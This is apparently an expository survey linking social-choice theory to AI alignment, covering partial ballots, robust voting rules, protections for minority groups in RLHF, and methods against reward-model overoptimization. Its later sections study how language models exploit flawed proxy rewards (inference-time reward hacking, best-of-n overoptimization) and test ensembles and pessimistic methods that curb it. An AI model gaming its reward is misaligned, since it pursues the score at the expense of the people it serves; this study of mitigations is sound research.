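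Bentert and Skowron compare two kinds of partial ranking, in which voters rank either their top few choices or a small random set of options. Asking each voter to compare just two random options gives unbiased estimates of the Borda scores, and in simulations a few hundred voters were usually enough for a reasonably good result. Random sets usually worked better than top choices, except when preferences had little or no structure. When voters rank their top three of ten options, even the best method can guarantee only an option with about 35% of the Borda winner's score.

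Relying on partial ballots gives power to whoever writes the questions. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows how this works when only first choices count. Suppose nine of ten residents most want a bus to the station, and one most wants a bus to the library. An official who favors the library asks residents only which destinations they like less than the library. One resident's answers put the library first, and the other nine residents' answers don't rule it out as their favorite. The library can be at most 8 votes behind the winner, while any other destination could be 10 behind, so minimax regret selects the library.

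Dey proves that, under most common scoring rules, a dishonest questioner can make any option win unless its true score is the lowest possible. Requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of options makes this manipulation computationally hard to plan in general, though not impossible. Complete ballots would prevent the manipulation, but the council would lose the savings from partial ballots.

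### Choosing a voting rule before anyone votes

A group may also have to choose a voting rule without knowing what it will vote on. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, consider members who will vote yes or no on future proposals. They judge a rule by each member's *responsiveness*, the probability that the outcome matches what that member wants. Responsiveness depends on how likely each combination of votes is, and the group knows only that the correct probability distribution is in a set P.

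Their standard resembles robust satisficing but applies to rules instead of options. Every rule has an *inverse rule* that always produces the opposite outcome, so a member with a responsiveness of 0.4 under the original would have 0.6 under the inverse. If nobody's responsiveness were above 1/2, everyone would do at least as well under the inverse, and the original would be hard to defend. A rule is *robust* if at least one member's responsiveness is above 1/2 under every distribution in P.

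That member can be a different person under each distribution. The main theorem shows that this loose-sounding standard is equivalent to a stricter one, provided that P contains every mixture of the distributions in it. A rule is robust exactly when there is one fixed set of weights wᵢ, none of them negative, such that

Σ wᵢ rᵢ(p) / Σ wᵢ > 1/2 for every distribution p in P,

where rᵢ(p) is member i's responsiveness under p.

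One half of the proof is easy, since a weighted average can't exceed 1/2 unless someone's responsiveness does. The other half uses a table with a row for each member and a column for each of the distributions whose mixtures make up P. Each entry is the member's responsiveness under that distribution, minus 1/2. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, either some weights on the rows make every column's total positive, or some weights on the columns make every row's total zero or negative, but not both. In the second case, the weights describe a mixture of distributions under which nobody's responsiveness is above 1/2. If the rule is robust, no such mixture exists, so the weights on the members must exist.

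Mixtures matter because a rule can meet the criterion under each distribution separately but not when the group doesn't know which distribution applies. Suppose a proposal needs unanimous support from three people, and exactly one of them opposes each proposal. If the opponent is always the same person, that person's responsiveness is 1, so the rule meets the criterion. If each of the three is equally likely to be the opponent, everyone's responsiveness is 1/3 and the rule doesn't meet it.

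Nakada and colleagues also examine a nine-member group that needs six yes votes to pass a proposal.

| Yes votes | Members who get their way under the two-thirds rule | Members who get their way under simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

In a group of nine, the two-thirds rule disappoints more members than it satisfies only when exactly five vote yes. If this happens with probability q, the average number of members who get their way is at least 5 − q. That is more than half the group if q is below 1/2, so the rule is robust if the group can be sure that q is below 1/2. If all the other votes were unanimous, the average would be more than half the group for any q below 0.9.

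Even a robust rule can be worse for everyone than another rule. If q is 0.3 and each member is equally likely to be among the five, switching to simple majority would raise everyone's responsiveness by 0.3/9, or about 3 percentage points.

### Voting under complete ignorance

If a group knows nothing about future votes, P must contain every possible distribution, including those that make one particular pattern of votes certain. Under such a distribution, each member's responsiveness is either 1 or 0, so the theorem requires the winning side to have more than half the total weight for every pattern of votes. Only weighted majority rules that can never tie meet this requirement.

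The two-thirds rule fails because every vote might be 5–4 in favor, with each member as likely as any other to be among the five. The proposal would then lose every time, and everyone's responsiveness would be 4/9. If the rule must treat all members alike, only simple majority with an odd number of members qualifies. A group with an even number can tie, so it has to give someone a casting vote.

Beating the inverse rule is a demanding requirement under complete ignorance. Nakada and colleagues show that if a rule meets this requirement, no other rule, even one that uses chance, would give every member at least the same responsiveness. Members also have no reason to vote dishonestly under such a rule.

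The standard assumes that everyone uses the same set P. If members used different sets, supporters and opponents of an amendment might each believe that more than two-thirds of the group agreed with them, and both would welcome a two-thirds rule because they expected to win. If the standard had to hold whatever each member believed, only a dictatorship would meet it.

The criterion sets a minimum standard for the group but doesn't protect any particular member. A dictatorship also passes when everyone shares the same P, because the dictator's responsiveness is always 1 and one person above 1/2 is enough. If the bus town voted every year between a network like A and one like B, main-road residents would outvote side-street residents every year under simple majority, but the rule would still be robust.

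Unequal weights could give the side streets more influence. Nakada and colleagues describe the economist Marc Fleurbaey's result that a weighted majority vote maximizes total expected utility when each person's weight is proportional to what they have at stake. The choice between A and B is worth 20 points to each main-road resident and 50 to each side-street resident. With those weights, B wins when 50s is greater than 20(1 − s), or when s is above 2/7. B's average utility also overtakes A's at that point, so the council could pick the network with the higher average without estimating s. It would still need to know the stakes, which it couldn't learn from a yes-or-no ballot.

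## Harm to minorities and whose threshold counts

Weighting votes by what people have at stake doesn't help side-street residents if there are too few of them. A council that wants to protect them regardless of their number can set a threshold for each group.

### An average threshold and a threshold for each group

Suppose the council requires an average utility of at least 55. Network A passes at every minority size the council considers, with averages of 82, 70 and 58, although each side-street resident gets only 10. A threshold on the average guards against errors in estimating that average, but it doesn't protect a group whose losses are offset by other people's gains. If the council instead requires at least 40 for each group, Network A fails and Network B passes, with 70 for one group and 60 for the other.

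If the rule instead requires that 70% of residents get at least 40, A becomes acceptable again when the minority is 25%, because the other 75% meet the threshold.

| Requirement | A if s = 0.10 | A if s = 0.25 | A if s = 0.40 | B at any s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 55 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least 40 for each group | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| At least 40 for 70% of residents | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

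The 70% rule protects only minorities larger than 30%, so it gives the least help to the groups that are easiest to outvote.

With group thresholds, the council no longer needs to know the minority's share, but the value of each network to a side-street resident becomes very important. Fifty interviews on the side streets could be more useful than a random survey of the whole town.

The council chose the threshold of 40, and residents might choose differently. If main-road residents require 80, B fails their threshold and A fails that of the side-street residents.

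A council can combine group thresholds with maximizing by choosing the option with the highest average among those that meet the thresholds. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this for an AI system when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They describe the system's behavior as a list of its average effects on those features, so each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries. The achievable lists form a convex set. A limit on the harm to a person or group cuts a flat slice off that set, and finding the best remaining point is still a linear problem. Protecting the worst-off person as much as possible is a special case.

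Suppose the bus company in the town could run A's timetable on some days and B's on others, and that residents care about their average utility over the year. Running A on 40% of days gives side-street residents exactly 40 and the town an average of 68.5 at s = 0.25, compared with 67.5 for running B every day.

### Protecting the minority by maximizing

A maximizer can reply that no threshold is needed if the score gives priority to people who are badly off. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first answer has higher *Nash welfare*, which is the product of people's utilities.

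More generally, the council could maximize the average of

u^ρ / ρ,

where u is a resident's utility. With ρ = 1 this is ordinary average utility, and as ρ approaches 0 it ranks options in the same way as the average logarithm, which is equivalent to Nash welfare. The curve bends more as ρ falls, so a point matters more to someone who has little.

| ρ | B beats A if the minority is larger than |
|---|---|
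| 1 | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% |
| 0 (logarithm) | 12.3% |
| −1 | 3.7% |
| −2 | 0.8% |

These scores are linear in s, so the council can again use its mean estimate of 0.25. B then scores highest in every row except the first, so maximizing any of those other scores protects the minority as well as the threshold of 40 does. Maximizing also avoids a sharp cutoff, whereas the threshold would reject A if it were worth 39 to side-street residents and accept it at 41. A has the highest logarithmic score in both cases, because the minority's loss is then small enough for the majority's gain to outweigh it.

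The two approaches lead to different choices when the minority is small. At s = 0.10, A wins on the logarithmic score and leaves a tenth of the town with 10. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies whose feedback to collect on a limited budget, proves that a low enough ρ makes the maximin allocation the only optimal one in its example, whatever positive weights the users have. How low ρ must be depends on the case. The extra weight a minority needs also depends on the case. For B to win on a weighted sum, each side-street resident must count as more than 3.6 people at s = 0.10 and almost 40 at s = 0.01.

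Choosing ρ is therefore about as hard to justify as choosing a threshold. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest building a small portfolio of policies so that, for each of a wide range of such rules, at least one policy is nearly optimal. People can then compare actual policies instead of arguing about the value of ρ.

### Thresholds based on rank

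Most of these methods depend on a common scale for utility, so stretching one group's scale can change the result. The scale of a person's rewards also can't be inferred from her behavior. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) replace each person's utility with a rank. They consider people who share an environment but have different reward functions and need a single policy, a rule for how to act in each situation.

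People can't simply rank every policy, because even the policies that never randomize grow exponentially in number with the number of situations. So the paper describes a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a convex shape with flat sides. A policy's rank for person i is

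Fᵢ(policy) = (volume of policies that i likes no better) / (volume of all policies).

A rank of 0.9 means that the policy is at least as good for that person as 90% of the possible policies. Adding a constant to a person's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change any of that person's ranks.

Voting rules are easy to adapt to this setting. Borda count adds up each policy's ranks. Under *α-approval*, a person approves a policy if she ranks it at α or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 0.9, people approve only their top tenth of policies. Finding the winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8, so no known method is fast in every case. In the paper's experiments with up to ten people, standard optimization software found winners in under ten minutes.

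The *proportional veto core* gives x% of the people the power to veto x% of the policies. A coalition blocks a policy if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up a larger share of all policies than the people outside the coalition make up of the population. To find a policy that no coalition can block, each of the n people in turn removes the policies they like least, about 1/n of the total volume. The remaining policy with the highest total reward wins.

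In the bus town, a policy is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of days on which the company runs A. Three main-road residents and one side-street resident represent a town with s = 0.25. The side-street resident strikes out everything above 0.75. The main-road residents each strike out another quarter, starting from the bottom, so only 0.75 remains. The veto core therefore divides the days in proportion to group size.

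*Quantile fairness* is closer to satisficing. A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for every person, and the paper's preferred rule makes q as high as possible. Running A on a fraction p of days has rank p for main-road residents and 1 − p for side-street residents, so the highest possible q is 1/2.

| Rule at s = 0.25 | Days on A | Main-road resident | Side-street resident | Average |
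|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, or Borda | 100% | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Proportional veto core | 75% | 85 | 22.5 | 69.4 |
| Highest quantile | 50% | 80 | 35 | 68.8 |
| Highest average with at least 40 for each group | 40% | 78 | 40 | 68.5 |
| Maximin over groups | 0% | 70 | 60 | 67.5 |

### A threshold that everyone can reach

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are and whatever they want. One such policy is at the center of gravity of the convex shape formed by the possible policies. The policies that a given person likes less lie on one side of a flat cut through that center. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the shape's volume on each side.

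No higher guarantee is possible for all cases. Suppose that 100 people each object to a different one of 100 actions. Any policy must take some action at least 1% of the time, and only 37% of all policies take that action at least that often. The policy's rank is therefore at most 37% for the person who objects. (The paper's own example has each person *favor* a different action, which gives about 63% under its definition. Reversing the preferences repairs the argument.)

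The center of gravity doesn't depend on what people want, so it is usually a poor choice. The algorithm instead tries different values of q. For each one, it calculates the reward each person needs to reach rank q, then uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone that much. If such a policy exists, the algorithm raises q; otherwise, it lowers q. Among the policies that reach the final q, it picks the one with the highest total reward.

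A rank of 1/e is always attainable, whereas a threshold in utility may be impossible to meet. But a high rank doesn't mean that a person is doing well, because rank depends on what else was possible. Suppose the bus company could also run no buses on some days, which would be worth 0 to everyone. Although nobody would ever choose this option, adding it raises the best q from 50% to about 90% and lowers the fraction of days on A from 50% to 34%.

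The paper tests the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time, while the unvisited ones drift toward an incident. Each person cares about some of the warehouses, and the researchers randomly varied the scale of people's penalties. The table shows the Gini index, where 0 means equal outcomes, and Nash welfare, which here is the geometric mean of people's rewards after rescaling each person's reward to run from 0 to 1.

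| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 people with random warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rule that produced the highest total almost ignored one person. Maximizing the minimum also did badly, because the person with the lowest raw number was often just someone whose numbers were on a large scale.

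The test favors ranks by design, because the scales were random and the researchers removed them before measuring the results. If larger penalties had reflected larger losses, it would have been right to use a rule that responded to them. In the bus town, ranks don't show that side-street residents have more at stake.

### Training a language model for its worst-off group

Early attempts to protect minorities in AI training maximized the score of the worst-off group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed why a single reward model fails small groups. Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons averages the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. If a group's preferences are distinctive, the fitted reward must differ from the group's own reward by at least an amount proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data.

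One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. As one group came to dominate the data, the reward model became worse than chance at predicting the other group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Their method doesn't need group labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model, at each step raising the score of the group currently worst off. On one dataset, the result beat the original language model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. Using a single reward model trained on data split 10:1 between the groups gave 55.1% and 45.1%. But the new method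 learned from users split evenly between the groups, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same even split, which gave 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, much of that difference could be chance.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a language model without a reward model. They include the user's group in the model's input and minimize the largest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices. Training gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high. Minimizing the worst-group loss is distributionally robust optimization with every mixture of the groups as the ambiguity set. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances the worst-group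 loss against the average.

Brodkey and colleagues point out that the group with the largest loss may not be the one the model serves worst. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can get its loss below 0.69. Another group might have a loss of 0.5 when 0.2 was achievable. Minimizing the largest loss concentrates on the first group, whose loss can't be reduced, and neglects the second.

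*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* argues that developers should address such problems in the training objective, since fixes after deployment don't remove the cause. The 2026 paper recommends preserving differences between groups while the reward model learns. Brodkey and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami that is closer to satisficing. It maximizes the whole population's welfare while keeping protected groups above specified minimums.

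### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different answers to different people, whereas a bus network has to be the same for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues use this flexibility to guarantee each group a result close to the best that any single policy could give it. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. During training, the method keeps a separate probability distribution over answers for each group and draws each user's answers from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. Each comparison the user makes then updates the distributions for all of their groups.

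Their main theorem limits how far any fixed distribution of answers could beat the learned policy within a group. The largest possible margin, in wins minus losses, is at most

8√x + 8x, where x = R × H / (T × p).

T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of the population. R is one less than the number of possible answers if the training procedure chooses which pairs to compare. H grows slowly with the number of groups, the required confidence and the permitted distance from the reference model. As the margin shrinks to zero, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favorite answer that the distance limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

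The dependence on p means that smaller groups need many more comparisons. With four answers, six groups, 95% confidence and the distance limit from the paper's experiments, reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 770,000 comparisons for a quarter of the population and about 20 million for 1% of it.

The method works much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The researchers tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, expertise and whether people work from home. Training used about 3,000 comparisons, for which the formula gives a margin of 1.8 for a quarter of the population. Since no margin can exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group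 fared worst.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average welfare but served their worst-off group less well than random choice did. Random choice is not a general remedy, because two of the six answers in the sky study were factually wrong. The group-specific policy did best in both studies, although the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

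The bus council can't use this solution because neither network is best for both groups. Side-street residents get six times as much from B as from A, while main-road residents get about 1.3 times as much from A as from B.

### What group thresholds cost

Group thresholds can give a few people great power over everyone else. Suppose 1% of the town lives in the hills and gets only 35 from B, and the only network that gives them 40 gives everyone else 42. A threshold of 40 for each group would require the council to build that network, and each main-road resident would lose 28 points and each side-street resident 18. Hill residents who understood the rule might also exaggerate how bad B was for them.

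The council could reserve group thresholds for serious harms, so few demands would trigger them. It could also use the proportional veto core, under which 1% of residents can veto only 1% of the policies. That limits extreme demands, but it gives equally little protection to a small group with a good case. Because the proportional veto core uses only rankings, residents gain nothing by exaggerating how much they care, though they can still lie about which policies they prefer.

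There may also be no option that meets every group's threshold. If the council required 65 for each group, both networks would fail. Lowering the shared threshold until one passed would select B at 60, which is the maximin choice, so a council that did this routinely would in effect be following maximin rather than using a threshold.

A group's average can hide people who aren't listed as a group of their own. An average of 60 on the side streets could mean that 80% of residents get 75 and the rest, perhaps those who can't walk to a stop, get 0. Listing more groups can help, and under Brodkey and colleagues' formula, going from 6 groups to 600 only about doubles the number of comparisons needed, provided that the smallest group stays the same size. Shapira and colleagues describe an approach that needs no list. It learns a collection of reward functions such that, for any two answers, the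 proportion of functions that score one higher matches the proportion of people who prefer it. A minority's view is then represented in some of the functions, but the developer still has to decide how much those functions should count. Neither approach helps people whom the survey never reached.

The council is also likely to know least about the smallest groups. A random survey of 1,000 residents would include about 10 from the hills. If utilities in the hills and elsewhere had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the hill residents' average would be about 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 for everyone else. To be 95% confident that the hill residents' true average reached 40, the council would need an estimate of at least 50.

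This uncertainty can mislead a council that looks for the worst-off group. If ten groups of that size were all truly at 50, the lowest estimate would average about 40. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, and the council could spend money helping a group that was no worse off than the others. Interviewing 100 people from each group would cut the standard error to 2 points, so this problem is the easiest to reduce.

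### When unanimity conflicts with giving everyone weight

A council that wants to respect everyone's preferences may be unable to when residents disagree about the future. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about whether roadworks will finish on time. The main-road group puts the chance at 60% and the side-street group at 40%. Under one proposal, each main-road resident gains 10 points and each side-street resident loses 10 if the work is on time, and the reverse happens if it is late. Running the scheme takes 1 point from everyone in either case. Each resident expects to gain 1 point overall, so everyone supports the proposal, but the town's average will fall by 1 point whatever happens. A council that gave the groups equal weight and used its own probabilities would have to reject the proposal despite its unanimous support.

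The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Philippe Mongin, proved that this problem is general. If people assign different probabilities to events, a planner who maximizes expected utility and always follows unanimous preferences must adopt one person's preferences and ignore the rest. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that planners mostly can't avoid this by being less certain.

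Nakamura lets each person treat some probability distributions as more plausible than others. A function c(p) is zero for the distributions that the person finds most plausible and higher for the rest. The person considers option f at least as good as option g if

(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p) for every distribution p.

Implausible distributions have a high c(p), so they rarely overturn a comparison. The theorem assumes that the planner's preferences take the same form, and that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about. If the planner respects every unanimous preference, the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to a constant, and

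c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ × cᵢ(p) for every person i and every p,

where c₀ is the planner's plausibility function and αᵢ is person i's weight.

To see why, suppose the inequality failed for someone at some p, so that the planner took p more seriously than that person did. Nakamura constructs a gamble that affects only that person, who considers it at least as good as a guaranteed outcome. Because of p, the planner considers it worse. Everyone else is indifferent, so the planner fails to respect unanimity.

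The planner must find at least one distribution most plausible, and c₀ is zero there. The inequality then forces cᵢ to be zero at the same distribution for everyone with a positive weight. Unless all the residents share a most plausible distribution, someone's weight must be zero. For example, if one group's only most plausible probability is 50% and the other's is 51%, the planner has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's view almost as plausible as its own.

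The theorem applies when residents have their own beliefs about something like future traffic. It doesn't apply to the original choice between A and B, because only the council is uncertain there. The roadworks example suggests giving up the promise to follow every unanimous preference, since the residents' agreement rests on beliefs that can't all be right. Earlier researchers avoided the impossibility for a simpler kind of preference by respecting unanimity only when people want the same outcomes and differ only in their beliefs. Nakamura finds that this restriction doesn't carry over neatly to graded plausibility, and leaves open whether a reasonable weaker promise would let the planner give everyone some weight.

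## Tests on language models

Language models are convenient for testing these rules because a developer can generate thousands of answers to one prompt and see which one each rule selects. Since 2023, researchers have compared plain maximizing to rules that use thresholds, penalties for uncertainty or limits on selection. Their experiments provide much more evidence about overoptimization than about minorities.

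### Thresholds during text generation

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to chatbots. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

To find a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers generated answers to test prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers took −12 as good enough.

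SITAlign doesn't retrain the language model. Instead, it changes the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. At each step it takes ten candidate tokens, has a model complete the answer from each one, and scores the completions. A token z then gets a probability proportional to

(original probability of z) × e^((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z)) / β),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected helpfulness and harmlessness of an answer that continues with z, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behavior. The weight λ is zero if the threshold is already met, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Calculating λ exactly for every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

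Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. The first leads to a helpfulness of 10 and a harmlessness of −20, and the second to 6 and −8. With β = 4 and no threshold, the first token would have a 73% chance of being chosen, and harmlessness would average −16.8. A λ of about 0.56 cuts that chance to a third and raises the average to −12. But the threshold applies only to the average, so a model that sampled from these probabilities would still choose the first token a third of the time.

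The researchers tested SITAlign on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared it mainly with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the researchers counted how often the method won or tied. SITAlign beat multi-objective decoding on helpfulness by 22.3% when harmlessness had to meet a threshold, and by about 10% when humor did. It also did better on summary quality when faithfulness to the source had to meet a threshold.

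SITAlign's gains may simply reflect a different trade-off, because multi-objective decoding did better on the objectives that had thresholds. SITAlign also uses a weighted sum, though its weights change from token to token. A fairer test would adjust the weights in multi-objective decoding until both methods were equally harmless. The thresholds were also lenient, because the researchers set them so that SITAlign would match or beat the baseline on a given objective half the time, which allows the other half of its answers to be worse.

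Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness leveled off. That supports the idea that more harmlessness isn't always worth pursuing, but the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. The five learned from the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided both the training labels and the "gold" scores.

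With best-of-n sampling for n up to 12,500, all three rules achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. When the researchers flipped a random 25% of the training labels, the advantage grew to about 75%, and of the three rules, only the mean overoptimized. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly lowered its gold score.

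The researchers flipped labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. This tests whether a method resists noise, but not whether it protects a minority with consistent objections.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that several reward models can share the same errors. They studied three tasks, two of which used human comparisons. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

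Combining five models worked better than using one, especially when the five had different pretraining. Taking the minimum of their scores did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues explain that taking the minimum discards every score but one, which hurts performance when the models are few or similar.

None of these rules removed the errors that all five models shared. Summaries became too long when the researchers trained for quality and too short when they trained for factual accuracy, and chatbots overused formulaic answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining models with a shared bias yields the policy that maximizes the biased average score.

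In the earlier example of 100 plans, the winner's true value averages 1.77 when each plan gets one score. Averaging five scores with independent errors would raise that to 2.29. If half of the error variance were common to all the scores, averaging five would raise it only to 1.98, and no number of extra scores could raise it above 2.05. A penalty for disagreement between the models couldn't correct the shared error either.

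Taking the minimum also requires the reward models to share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose one model scores answers X and Y at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The minimums are 0 and 1, so Y wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores wouldn't change its predictions about which answer people prefer, but the minimums would become 3 and 1, so X would win. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the problem by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

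Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one 1.3-billion-parameter model three output layers, each producing its own score. This reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning compared with using a single score, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

### Pessimism without a reward model

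Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. PEPO, the method introduced in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), is meant to be more cautious. It divides the pairs into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each part. The faster version of PEPO gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

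For example, if one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. PEPO rescales these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second token becomes the most likely because both models give it a moderate probability, even though it isn't the most likely token in either model.

The researchers trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on comparisons derived from GPT-4's scores. Llama 3 70B then judged each model's answers to 805 prompts against the same model's answers from before preference training. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and then stayed steady, as long as the researchers used enough add-ons (two or three). Using more add-ons reduced performance in two of the models, because each add-on had less data to learn from.

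| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The two competing methods in the table are also designed to prevent overoptimization. One of them, χ²PO, treats distance from the reference model as a sign of uncertainty, which makes sense only if the training answers came from that model or a similar one. Barla and colleagues use a simulation with three options to show how this can go wrong. The best option made up 93% of the data, but the reference model chose it only 0.025% of the time, so χ²PO discounted its high score and picked a worse option. PEPO chose the best option because its estimates for that option agreed.

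If developers divided the data by group instead, the same minimum would favor answers that are reasonably likely under every group's model. Barla and colleagues did not test this, and GPT-4's scores do not come from separate groups of people.

### Limits and penalties on best-of-n

The simplest way to limit best-of-n sampling is to choose a smaller n. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile on the proxy score, as a fraction from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average true value of best-of-n is then

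n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

The average value of the answer that best-of-n picks peaks at 0.62 when n = 4 and is only 0.07 when n = 50. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top quarter of answers would average 0.68. It picks a worthless answer slightly more often than best-of-4 does (20% of the time, compared with about 19%), but it never picks an answer from the bottom three-quarters.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions the true value has at most one peak or one trough as n, the number of answers drawn, increases. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true scores to find the peak. It can also tune a softer rule, which draws n answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers a greater chance.

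In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the proxy was wrong about the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, the tuned soft rule's true score was 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n's. The researchers also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a larger reward model's preferences, and tuning again avoided the decline that occurs when n is too large. But the algorithm needs some true scores, so although these results show that a good limit exists, they don't show how a developer with only the proxy could find it.

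*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) explains why n is a poor safeguard. One part of the paper's bound on the loss from best-of-n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows with √n, because the answer selected from a larger sample is also more likely to be one the proxy overrates.

The paper's alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the sample size from the strength of selection. In the notation used for quantilizers, it aims to give answer a the probability

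D(a) × max(0, (U(a) − c) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff are never chosen, as with a quantilizer, but above it the probability rises in a straight line with the score. In Gans's three-answer example, β = 0.05 gives the trick answer a 5% chance. If the trick answer's score rose from 0.64 to 1, its chance would rise to 19%, whereas under the KL penalty it went from 6% to 99.8%.

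One experiment compared inference-time pessimism with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. On grade-school math problems with the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, the two methods performed about equally. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

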